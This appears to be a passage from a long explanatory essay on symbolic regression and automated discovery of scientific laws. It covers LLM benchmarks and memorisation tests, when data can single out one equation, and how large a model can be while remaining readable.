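The Feynman equations appear in many textbooks, so a language model may have memorised them, an advantage PySR does not have. *LLM-SRBench* makes it harder to rely on memory, with 239 problems in two parts. LSR-Transform takes known formulas and solves them for a different variable, so the pendulum formula might become L = gT²/4π². LSR-Synth contains artificial laws in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.

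When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best system recovered only 31.5% of the formulas in its best part. A later system, *SR-Scientist*, uses a language model as an agent that writes code to analyse the data, tests its equations and revises them. In October 2026 a laboratory at Tsinghua University released SRHarness, which supplies such an agent with ready-made tools for analysis, fitting and conventional search. It also stores every candidate formula with its error and complexity, so that the agent can return to an earlier idea after a long search. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives these symbolic recovery rates for LSR-Transform:

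| Agent | Language model | With names | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| Codex (a general coding agent) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | not given | 20.72% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | not given | 68.47% |

The last column comes from a version of the test that leaves out the scientific background and the meanings of the variables. LSR-Transform has 111 problems, so SRHarness solved 104 with this information and 81 without it. Not all of the 23-problem difference comes from memorisation. A physicist who knows that a variable is a temperature also uses that knowledge, for example to rule out formulas that take its sine. Memorisation can also still help without this information, because a rearranged textbook formula keeps much of its familiar shape.

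The result without names is still strong evidence that these agents can find structure in numbers. SRHarness recovered more than three times as many laws as Codex with the same language model, so much of the improvement came from the tools and records. Its lead over Codex with GPT-5.5 is less certain. The lead is five equations, and a difference of a few points may mean little because SRHarness's starting scores in other tests without names were 74.47% and 79.28%.

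For LSR-Synth, 机器之心 reports SRHarness's numerical accuracy instead of its symbolic recovery rate. Outside the training range, accuracy was between 78% and 96%, depending on the scientific field. With a newer DeepSeek model, the overall figure rose to 92.41%. These scores are not comparable with the recovery rates in the table, because predicting accurately is easier than recovering the law. A formula that predicts well outside the training range is more likely to be right, but a wrong formula that closely approximates the law can also predict well there if the new range is not very different.

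### Changing the laws of nature

Another way to defeat memorisation is to alter a real law and test whether a model detects the change. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 118 research problems in six disciplines, starting from published formulas that scientists still hope to improve. For each problem, AI agents proposed new versions of a formula, and a series of checks removed the physically implausible ones. For example, one published law describes how strongly the ground shakes during an earthquake, and the altered version adds a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel.

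Huang and colleagues fitted each altered law's constants to the original data and built a simulator that adds realistic noise. A language model starts with no data, chooses a limited number of inputs to try, and has to work out the law from the simulator's outputs. Another language model then compares the submitted formula with the hidden one. Its judgements agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

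GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, the best result among 14 models. Older models did much worse, and GPT-4o-mini never succeeded. The models had at most 30 turns and, where the setting was adjustable, used medium reasoning effort, so these figures are not the limit of what the models can do.

To measure how much the models relied on memory, the team asked each one to write the published formula from the names of the variables alone. All 14 could do this for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The models then recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of the well-known problems but 61% of the unknown ones. They recovered the complete law, including the new terms, in 12% to 13% of problems, however well known the formula was. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, every model found the published form but none found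 the addition.

Memory therefore seems to supply the familiar part of an answer but not help with the rest. A test that gave full marks for the published part would have made the models look much better at discovery than they are. GPT-6 depended less on memory than this might suggest, since it still recovered 39% of the complete laws in cases where no model knew the published formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in earlier models, which sometimes did well on a research project despite low scores on questions about its individual steps.

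### Better fit, worse science

Huang and colleagues also gave the models the original data and asked for any formula that predicted better than the published ones. This task had no hidden law to recover. They scored each formula's fit on held-out data, giving 50 points for matching the best published formula and 100 for perfect predictions. They separately checked each formula against requirements from the scientific literature, such as how it should behave at extreme values.

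GPT-6 averaged 51 points, so it roughly matched the best published formulas. It beat them on 59% of the problems where no model could recall the formula and on 36% of those where every model could. Famous formulas may be harder to improve. On one obscure problem, the efficiency of industrial chillers, GPT-5.5 scored 81, cutting the best published formula's error by about 62%.

Fit was a poor guide to whether a formula met the scientific requirements. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more of the requirements 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to only 66.4% when the difference in fit was large. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

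Success on real data did not predict recovery of the altered law either. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula for the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide on real data, but found only the general trend in the altered version. It did worse than the published formula for how crystals bend light of different colours, but recovered the altered law completely.

Some models also found good formulas but didn't submit them. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 14 points higher for fit than the one it chose, while the difference was only three or four points for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini choose among five finished formulas from separate attempts, in 60% of cases it passed over one that was at least as good as its choice in both fit and scientific validity, and better in one. More searching helps little if a model can't recognise its best result. But some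 wrong choices were unavoidable because the models didn't have the held-out data.

*EurekaBench* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in longer investigations, such as finding a law for the flow of an ice shelf. The AI agents focused on predictive accuracy and beat human scientists at it, but showed far less scientific insight. In MechBench, a test from the laboratory behind SRHarness, agents also recovered laws more often than the mechanisms that produce them.

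### Material laws from real experiments

Scientists searching for an unknown law cannot check a formula against the correct one, but they can test it on new data, compare it with existing formulas, check whether it makes physical sense, or carry out an experiment that it suggests. Recent discoveries vary considerably in how many of these checks they have passed.

Engineers need formulas for how a material deforms under a given force, temperature and speed of loading, for instance to predict how a car body will behave in a crash. The usual formulas, which experts devise and fit to experiments, often work poorly under other conditions. According to *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律* (陈, 2026), a team at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo developed a search method called GraphED to find better formulas, and published the results in *Science Advances* in September 2026.

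GraphED searches for a single formula structure that fits several materials at once, with different constants for each material. It represents a formula as a graph whose nodes are variables and operators and whose connections carry the constants. Templates keep the graph small, so the search does not return long, deeply nested formulas.

Fitting several data sets together can expose lucky imitations. The formula T = L + 0.92 works on Earth only because the period there happens to grow by about one second for each extra metre of string. On the Moon, where the period is about 4.94√L, it would fail badly, whereas a√L fits both places with a different a. (A straight line with an adjustable slope would survive this test, so it does not catch everything.)

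The team applied GraphED to real measurements of alloy steel, lithium metal and oil-filled rubber, and its formulas beat the traditional ones for these materials. 陈 does not give the size of the improvement or the formulas themselves. The result suggests that an automated search can improve on formulas that experts wrote by hand. It is weaker evidence that the new formulas are the true laws of these materials, because they could beat the old ones just by being better approximations.

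### Three equations for the North Atlantic

A team led by Andrew Nicoll at Oxford had a harder problem, because nobody can repeat an ocean's history under different conditions. MacLeod's *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability* describes how the team used SINDy to study slow swings in North Atlantic surface temperature, the air pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland, and rainfall over the ocean. The first affects hurricanes and droughts, and the second affects winter weather in Europe. Scientists still debate how they influence each other.

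The team produced hundreds of candidate models from monthly records for 1950 to 2022. As a compromise between accuracy and simplicity, they picked a model with three equations, one for each quantity, and checked it against records from 1900 to 1939, which they had not used to build it. The equations showed some skill at predicting statistics of sea temperature and rainfall several years to a decade ahead.

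They also produced a cycle of about 20 years in all three quantities, although the team had fitted them only to changes from one month to the next. This is encouraging because nobody had put the cycle in. The researchers interpret it as a slowly fading oscillation of the ocean, driven by the air pressure pattern. But the 40 years of early records contain only about two such cycles, which is too few to test it thoroughly.

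The rainfall terms were among those that appeared most consistently across the candidate models. They are therefore less likely to be an accident of choosing one model from hundreds, though all the candidates came from the same records and could share the same mistake. The terms are physically plausible because rain releases heat into the air as it forms and makes the sea less salty, which can slow the currents that carry heat north. The team proposes that air pressure responds differently to sea temperature when rainfall is above normal, and plans to check this against further observations.

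MacLeod does not mention any other forecast that the equations beat. A useful comparison would be with a simple rule, such as assuming that the next decade will resemble the last, and with a neural network trained on the same records. The cloud-cover researchers made comparisons of this kind, so their equation's accuracy is easier to judge.

### A prediction tested in the laboratory

In influence-guided symbolic regression, a language model proposes terms for a formula and the program keeps the most useful. Saveliev and colleagues applied the method to genomic data on RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, to find a formula for how much the enzyme pauses, which it often does as it works. The search recovered influences that biologists already knew about. It also returned a term for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA, which suggested a connection with pausing that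 was new to them.

The team then treated cells, sequenced their genetic material, and found support for the connection between methylation and pausing. This is better evidence than a good score on held-out records, because the researchers intervened in the cells instead of only predicting more data of the same kind. But many different formulas could contain a methylation term, and the experiment did not show that this one has the right form.

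## Can data single out one equation or one set of variables?

The formula with the methylation term is one case of a problem that Breiman saw throughout statistics. In a passage Rudin quotes, two statisticians fit different models to the same data, and both models pass the standard tests but "give different pictures of nature's mechanism". So although the Rashomon effect makes an accurate simple model more likely to exist, it also weakens that model as evidence about the world. Rudin accepts this and recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on any single model.

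### When noise hides part of a law

The pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) holds only for small swings. For wider swings, the period is longer by a fraction of about θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians. At 10 degrees this is 0.19%, or 4 milliseconds for a two-second pendulum. If the student's timings are off by about 1%, or 20 milliseconds, the difference is too small to detect, and a search program will select the shorter formula without θ. At 60 degrees the true period is 7.3% longer, which is detectable even in a single timing.

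Seeing that a pendulum's period depends on its swing angle is easier than telling which formula fits. At 60 degrees, the two formulas from the previous section, T₀(1 + θ²/16) and T₀/√cos(θ/2), give periods 6.9% and 7.5% longer than T₀, which are too close for single timings with 1% errors to distinguish.

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out how much noise makes a formula impossible to learn by any method. They generated data from known formulas, added random errors, and ranked candidates by description length. This is the amount of information needed to write down the formula and then the data with the formula's help, so both long formulas and poor fits cost more. With small errors, the true formula always won. As the errors grew, other formulas began to beat it, and eventually the winner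 was usually something trivial, such as a constant. The constant overtakes the true formula when the typical error reaches about

s = √[vN / (2D + (k − 1) log N)]

where v is the variance of the true formula's output over the measured range, N is the number of measurements and k is the number of constants in the formula. D is the extra information needed to write the formula instead of a constant. The result is an upper limit, because some third formula may overtake the true one earlier.

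Suppose the pendulum's true law were T₀(1 + aθ²), with T₀ and a to be fitted, and D were 10. With 100 timings spread evenly over swings of up to 10 degrees, the limit is an error of about 0.1%. The student's timings are ten times too rough for that, so the student would need about 9,000 of them. With 100 timings spread over swings of up to 60 degrees, the limit rises to about 4%.

Even when the true formula was impossible to learn, the selected formula predicted new data about as well as possible given the noise. So good predictions from very noisy data are not evidence that a formula is right.

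### Every short formula for the expansion of the universe

A search can also return the wrong formula because it never tried the right one. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, avoided this by trying every formula up to a certain size. With one variable, adjustable constants and six operators, there are 5.2 million valid formulas of up to ten nodes. Removing duplicates such as x + a and a + x left 134,234. The program fitted their constants and ranked them by description length.

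Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports a test on noise-free data from a bell curve. Of five other search programs, only one found the curve, and in a needlessly long form. However, a full run of the exhaustive method takes about 200 hours of processor time, computing time grows exponentially with the number of nodes, and the program handles only one input variable.

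Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira applied it to the history of cosmic expansion. In the standard theory, the Friedmann equation gives the expansion rate H as

H² = A + Bx³

where x is how many times larger distances between galaxies are now than when the light we see set out. The constants A and B reflect the amounts of dark energy and matter. One data set used the ages of stars in old galaxies, and the other used exploding stars (supernovae).

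| Data | Best formula | Rank of the Friedmann equation | Odds in favour of the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 measurements from old galaxies | H² = Ax² | 39th | 1,240 to 1 |
| 1,590 supernovae | H² = Axˣ | 37th | 136 to 1 |

The Friedmann equation fits both data sets slightly better than the top-ranked equations, so these odds don't refute it. It ranks lower because it takes more information to write down, and the data are too weak for its better fit to make up for that. The success of xˣ may be a coincidence. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy, xˣ and the Friedmann equation give expansion rates that differ by only about 1% at x = 1.5, but by a factor of 3.4 at x = 4, well outside the data.

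The researchers also generated artificial measurements from the Friedmann equation. With errors of 20%, similar to those in the real galaxy data, the search needed about 1,000 measurements to rank the equation first. Halving the errors reduced this to a few hundred, and ten could be enough with errors of 5%. Improving precision would therefore help more than adding measurements.

Desmond reports a similar result for galaxy rotation. Stars and gas far from a galaxy's centre orbit faster than the gravity of its visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. The exhaustive search looked for a formula linking the observed acceleration to the part that visible matter produces. Many formulas performed better than the usual MOND formulas. In nearly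 all the likely formulas, the observed acceleration levels off at a constant as the pull of visible matter vanishes, whereas in MOND it falls towards zero.

This result is not strong evidence against MOND, because the search favoured the same wrong behaviour when the astronomers ran it on artificial data generated from a MOND formula. The real measurements cover too narrow a range, with too much uncertainty, to settle the question either way.

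### Several equations for one motion

Even perfect measurements can leave a choice of equations if the system passes through too few states. Two equations fit the same data exactly whenever the difference between them is zero at every observed state. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Well-Definedness of Physical Law Learning*, give the example of a single hump of water that keeps its shape as it travels. Its height u at position x and time t satisfies both of these equations, where subscripts stand for rates of change:

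uₜ = −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ

uₜ = −cuₓ

The first is the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water, in suitable units, and the second describes waves that all travel at the same speed c. Measuring one hump, however many times, cannot distinguish them. A second hump, twice as tall, would tell the two equations apart, because it would travel twice as fast as the original under the first equation and at the same speed under the second.

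Scholl and colleagues work out when data determine a single equation. If the equation is a weighted sum of chosen terms, as in SINDy, the weights are unique when no term equals a weighted sum of the others throughout the data. Data from a single hump fail this test because the two right-hand sides above are equal everywhere on it. If researchers allow every continuous function, the equation is unique only if the data come arbitrarily close to every possible state, which real experiments rarely achieve. Uniqueness therefore depends on which alternatives researchers allow. The 2024 preprint of *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* extends the tests to noisy data and gives thresholds for judging whether an equation is unique.

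The same problem arises with a frictionless pendulum. For small swings, and with time measured in suitable units, the angular acceleration is −θ, where θ now means the angle at each moment. The sum θ² + ω², where ω is the angular speed, stays constant during a swing. If the student releases the pendulum from 0.1 radians, this sum is always 0.01, so the formula −100θ(θ² + ω²) gives exactly the same accelerations as −θ. If the student releases it from 0.2 radians instead, that formula gives an initial acceleration four times too large.

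Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove that this happens in any system with a conserved quantity of this kind, if the candidates include every function that has a power series. Chaotic systems can be easier because they pass through many more states. One path of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, is enough to determine its equations. Friction can also help. A damped oscillator, like the one used to test SINDy, goes through ever smaller swings, so in principle one path determines its law. Shumaylov and colleagues suggest that researchers have overlooked the problem because most of the systems used for testing are chaotic.

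The theorem is less discouraging in practice than it sounds. A false law for the frictionless pendulum needs an extra factor for each new size of swing it fits, so it gets longer as the student records more sizes. A search that prefers short formulas will then reject it.

### Hidden variables and mechanisms

Unmeasured variables can leave the mechanism open even when the formula for the measurements is certain. Suppose a patient swallows a drug, and its level in the blood after t hours is

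1.5(e^(−t) − e^(−3t))

The drug may pass from the gut into the blood at a rate of 1 per hour and leave the blood at 3 per hour, with 3 units absorbed in total. Or it may enter at 3 per hour and leave at 1 per hour, with 1 unit absorbed. Both cases give exactly this curve, but half of the drug in the blood disappears every 14 minutes in the first case and every 42 minutes in the second. Blood samples alone can't settle which is right because nobody has measured the drug in the gut, but injecting the drug into a vein would settle it.

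MechBench, the benchmark from the laboratory behind SRHarness, tests laws and mechanisms separately. According to 机器之心, its builders started from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and altered them so that a model could not recite a textbook answer. An AI agent sees the observations and the scientific background, and must supply both the law and the mechanism behind it. To check the mechanism, the builders use it to calculate an internal quantity that the law leaves open. For planets, the law might describe the orbits, while the check asks for the acceleration towards the Sun. These are the results on a core set of 80 problems:

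| Language model in the Codex agent | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanism wrong when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

When given the correct law, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 45% of the mechanisms, so finding the law was a large part of its difficulty but not all of it. GPT-6 Astra more than tripled the older model's original score on mechanisms, so the weakness is shrinking quickly. However, on the hardest problems, with five alterations each, GPT-6 Astra recovered half of the laws and only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

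Ambiguous data should not be the cause of these failures, because the builders removed problems in which a rival mechanism explained the observations equally well. Scientists can't choose their problems this way. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of this type, notes that real data sets rarely identify one fully specified mechanism. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) argues that such ambiguity is normal when researchers have many indirect measurements and no experiments, and that language models make it more dangerous because they can write a coherent explanation for any of the competing mechanisms.

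Measuring the hidden variables does not always solve the problem. In *Unsatz* (2026), AI agents buy experiments in simulated worlds and try to write a program that reproduces each world's behaviour. When four agents repeated 18 of the worlds with every hidden state recorded, they still failed in 55 of 72 attempts. In 268 of 490 failures in the main tests, the agent had enough data to fit the true program, which passed once the researchers fitted its constants to the agent's experiments. This suggests that many agents failed because they never came up with the right structure, though it does not prove that the same experiments ruled out every rival program.

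### Choosing the variables

Before searching for a law, someone has to decide what to measure, and a law can be short in one set of variables and long in another. In terms of its angle, the pendulum's law is

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

If the student films the pendulum and records the weight's position instead, with x measured sideways and y upwards from the pivot, the same motion needs two longer equations:

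d²x/dt² = −x(v² − gy)/L²

d²y/dt² = −g − y(v² − gy)/L²

Here v is the weight's speed. These equations aren't unique either. Since x² + y² always equals L², the student could replace L² with x² + y² wherever it appears. Measuring positions in pixels would add constants for the camera's placement and scale. If the inputs were instead the brightness of thousands of separate pixels, there would be no short law.

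In 2019 Kathleen Champion and colleagues had a computer learn the variables and the law together. They joined SINDy to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Training penalises poor reconstructions, but it also penalises numbers that don't follow a short equation. Such a network can still settle on different variables. If it chose z = sin θ instead of the angle, then for swings below 90 degrees the law would be

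d²z/dt² = −z(dz/dt)²/(1 − z²) − (g/L)z√(1 − z²)

which is just as accurate. The penalty on length favours the angle, but only because the angle makes the equation shorter.

A program can find a sufficient set of variables for describing a system without finding one that people understand. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues used a program to estimate from video how many variables a system needs. A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, needs four: two angles and two speeds of rotation. The program's estimate was close to four, but the researchers had trouble matching the variables it produced to familiar quantities.

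Units offer an older way to choose. The period of a pendulum might depend on its length, its mass, gravity and the largest angle of the swing. The only independent combinations without units are T√(g/L) and the angle, so the law must have the form

T√(g/L) = f(θ)

where θ is again the largest angle. The mass drops out, and a search with four inputs becomes a search with one. The units give no information about f, however.

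Engineers have faced this difficulty for decades with the friction of turbulent flow in pipes. The friction depends on two dimensionless quantities, the Reynolds number (flow speed times pipe diameter, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity) and the height of the bumps on the wall relative to the diameter. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) quotes researchers who say that, more than eighty years on, the formula connecting these quantities to friction is still unknown. The choice of quantities isn't unique either, because multiplying the two gives a Reynolds number that uses bump height instead of diameter, and this could replace either one.

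Researchers can also build an important discovery into their variables without noticing. Studies of galaxy rotation usually add up the pull of gas and stars before searching for a formula. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) instead gives its program the two contributions separately, to test whether it finds that they act through a single combined acceleration. In a check with artificial accelerations based on a known combination, the program recovered the planted relation.

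### Ways to narrow the choice

Scientists can rule out many formulas from what they already know. Prior-guided symbolic regression, for example, checks formulas for physical plausibility, but Xiao and colleagues' proof of its guarantee assumes that the true law passes every check. Checking units rules out T = L + 0.92 for the pendulum but doesn't distinguish between the two formulas for wide swings, since an angle has no units. The student needs theory to choose between those, and Newton's laws give the exact period at any angle.

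Known physics can also make the unknown part of a model unique. Holler and Morina (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove this for a large class of equations in which neural networks supply the missing terms. The proof requires complete, noise-free measurements. The unique solution is the one that is smallest by a chosen mathematical measure, but the smallest correction need not be the true one, as the example of the absorbed decay constant showed.

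When data are scarce, the choice of formula can depend on which kinds of formula the search favours. Desmond's example is inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe, which theorists can test against only three measured numbers. With a penalty for length alone, the exhaustive search chose exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) for the energy of the field φ that drove inflation. Desmond thought this unlikely to come from any sensible theory. The program then learned, from a catalogue of published theories, which combinations of operators physicists use, and chose a(b + (log φ)²) or aφ^(b/φ), depending on the operators available. These look more reasonable, but partly because the program now favours formulas that resemble existing theories. That preference makes the true formula harder to find if it is unlike anything in the catalogue.

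A new experiment is better evidence than a preference for one formula, especially under conditions where the remaining formulas give different predictions. Releasing a pendulum from 170 degrees, making a taller wave or injecting the drug would each separate rivals that more data of the same kind could not. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a language model chooses its own experiments. The tests include enzyme reactions, where it must also find out which variables matter, and gene networks, where it can disturb the system and observe the response. Astronomers can't rerun the expansion of the universe, so they have to look for older light or measure more precisely.

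If several models remain, researchers can report what they have in common. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019 that a variable's importance should be given as a range, from the lowest to the highest value it has in any good model. Suppose a model predicts an outcome as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs have a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are both 1, the lowest mean squared error is 1, and any model with an error of up to 1.05 counts as good. The range for w₁ then depends on how closely the inputs are correlated:

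| Correlation between the inputs | Lowest good weight | Highest good weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| 0.99 | −0.59 | 2.59 |

At a correlation of 0.9, every good model of this form uses x₁, which is a much stronger finding than the weight of x₁ in a single model. At 0.99, some good models ignore x₁ and others reverse its effect, so a scientist shouldn't claim that x₁ matters. The range covers only the chosen class of models and the measured variables, and it can't show whether x₁ stands in for an unmeasured cause.

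The artificial galaxy data showed that even a feature shared by nearly all good models can be wrong. The astronomers discovered this only because they had created the data themselves. Before announcing a law, other researchers can run the same check by generating data from each serious rival, with realistic noise and range, and seeing whether their search can tell the rivals apart.

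## When are sparse models and equations too large to read?

Even when only one equation fits the data, it may be too long to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) describes a model that predicts loan defaults by multiplying powers of 42 facts about a loan. Nothing in the formula is hidden, but few people would read all of it. How large a model can be and still be readable depends on whether people need to understand one prediction or the whole model, and on how its parts combine.

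### One prediction or the whole model

A ten-level decision tree can have 1,024 end points, but reading one prediction takes at most ten questions. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits its trees to six levels for this reason, so a path has at most six questions and a tree at most 63. In a generalized additive model (GAM), however, every curve contributes to every prediction, so understanding one prediction from a GAM with 30 variables requires consulting all 30 curves.

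A large decision tree may be good enough for a loan applicant who wants to know why they were refused, because they need to read only one path through it. A regulator who wants to know how the tree treats everyone has to read all of it.

Researchers usually report a model's size without testing whether people can read the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts the nonzero weights in linear models and the nodes in trees, because human judgements of readability are hard to standardise. It compares these counts only between models of the same kind. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes its formulas as small enough that they might be interpretable, but does not try to interpret them.

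### How much people can keep in mind

Rudin and many others cite a limit of about seven items that people can hold in memory, which the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. An item can be a group of smaller ones. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In 2001 Nelson Cowan proposed a lower limit of about four items when people can't group or rehearse them.

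Both numbers are limits on what people can hold in memory, not on how many rows a scorecard may have. A reader can look back at a printed model, so a doctor who adds up a card with 20 rows has to remember only the running total.

Memory matters more when the effect of one variable depends on others, because the reader has to consider them all together. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 people experienced in analysing data to interpret graphs of interactions. Their accuracy fell between three and four interacting variables, and with five they did no better than chance. A GAM with 20 separate curves may therefore be easier to understand than a single function of five interacting variables.

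### Experiments with readers

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

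People who saw the two weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which is close to what Lipton calls simulatability. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, so even eight numbers can be too many for people to guess a model's predictions well. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people given the black box that used eight facts. They would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than they were.

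Most surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected a large error less than people who could not. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The difference between the groups appeared again in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. It disappeared in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

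This is a good reason not to show every user the whole model by default, but a weaker argument against transparency. The researchers had found the misleading apartments by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail. A doctor could notice the strange result for asthma patients the same way. People may find faults more easily when they study a model in advance than when they use it case by case. The participants were also members of the public with a few minutes' practice, and specialists might do better.

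Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found in *Rules or Weights?* that the form of a model mattered more than its size. They gave 340 people a simplified description of a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. The description was a tree with two or three levels, a list of three or six weights, or a mixture of the two. Participants guessed the network's answers, sometimes with the description in view and sometimes from memory.

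People who used the tree were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see it, but only 63.9% for both from memory. People who used the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, and reached 72.3% for wine from memory. For mushrooms, where the relations were less linear, they were right only 65.6% of the time with the weights in view. The number of levels or weights made no significant difference, but the largest tree had only eight end points, so this doesn't show that size is unimportant in general. People made many mistakes even with these small trees. The descriptions matched the network in 90% of cases, so anyone who applied the tree perfectly would have been right far more often.

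The effect of size also depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no sign that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate, a task that does not require them to calculate a prediction.

Lage and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Each person used handwritten rules about the meals or medicines that suited an imaginary alien, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. In separate experiments, the researchers varied the number of rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition appeared.

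Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six. Repeating a condition had no clear effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and separate definition than when the rules included its full definition. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the researchers had told people to prioritize it. New concepts may be easier for experts, since a doctor already knows what "hypertension" means.

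In both studies, people found it harder to say how changing the inputs would affect the answer. In the wine task, people tried to change the network's answer by altering one measurement, and they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. Even small models may therefore be poor guides to what someone should do differently.

### Why a short formula can be hard to read

The node counts that programs such as PySR use can be a poor guide to readability. In *Interpreting Microbiome Relative Abundance Data Using Symbolic Regression* (2024), formulas that separated cancer patients from healthy people averaged 19.55 nodes. When the search could use extra functions, such as one for whether a microbe was present, the average fell to 14.55. The formulas are clearly simpler by node count, but readers have to learn what each new function means, and new concepts slowed Lage's participants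 most.

The count also doesn't reflect repetition. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (2025) describes a search that can use the same piece of a formula in several places, so a reader has to work it out only once. The paper argues that two pieces that look different but compute nearly the same thing would take much longer to understand. For example, x(x + 2) and (x + 1)² − 1 are always equal, but many readers would not notice.

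Nesting makes an equation harder to read than length does. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to the length of a model's description. By that measure, the formula exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) from the search for theories of cosmic inflation is very simple. Yet few people could guess that raising φ from −1 to 0 cuts the result by a factor of about 55,000. To see why, a reader has to work out the exponentials one at a time, from the inside out.

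In 2020 Marco Virgolin and colleagues tried to measure this effect. They surveyed more than 300 people, who had to calculate a formula's output or say how it would change with one variable. From the answers, and from how confident people were in them, the team fitted a readability score:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n is the number of operations, and f is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and logarithms. The variable c is the number of times one of these operations acts directly on the result of another.

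The formulas sin x + cos y and sin(cos(x + y)) have the same number of nodes, operations and functions, but the second scores 4.5 points lower because its functions are nested. Adding one more variable to a sum adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by only 0.9 points, so one instance of nesting lowers it as much as five extra terms. The exact weights depend on the formulas in the survey and the people who answered it, so researchers who use logarithms every day might want a smaller penalty for them.

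Genetic searches also tend to produce needlessly long formulas, a problem known as bloat. Useless pieces can spread because they protect the useful ones from random changes. Suppose one formula has four nodes, all useful, and another has the same four plus 16 that do nothing because the formula multiplies them by zero. A random change to one node always affects a useful part of the short formula, but it does no harm to the long one about four times in five, so copies of the long formula are more likely to stay accurate and survive. PySR occasionally simplifies its formulas, which helps limit bloat.

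A scientist without much mathematical training may be unable to understand even a short formula. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) discusses using a language model to describe formulas in words. Such a description is a post-hoc explanation of a transparent model, and like other post-hoc explanations it may be unfaithful, so a separate step turns it back into a formula and compares the result with the original. Checking is much easier than with a black box because the exact formula is short enough to compare.

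### Shortening a long equation

If a transparent model is too long, a modeller can cut it and measure how much accuracy is lost. The loan model that Lumadjeng and colleagues started from has the form

z = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × x₄₂^β₄₂

and turns z into a probability of default. An input with an exponent close to zero has little effect, so they removed the inputs with the smallest exponents. They scaled all inputs to lie between 0.01 and 10.01, which limits the damage. If the removed exponents add up to 0.1, ignoring their signs, z can change by a factor of at most about 1.6.

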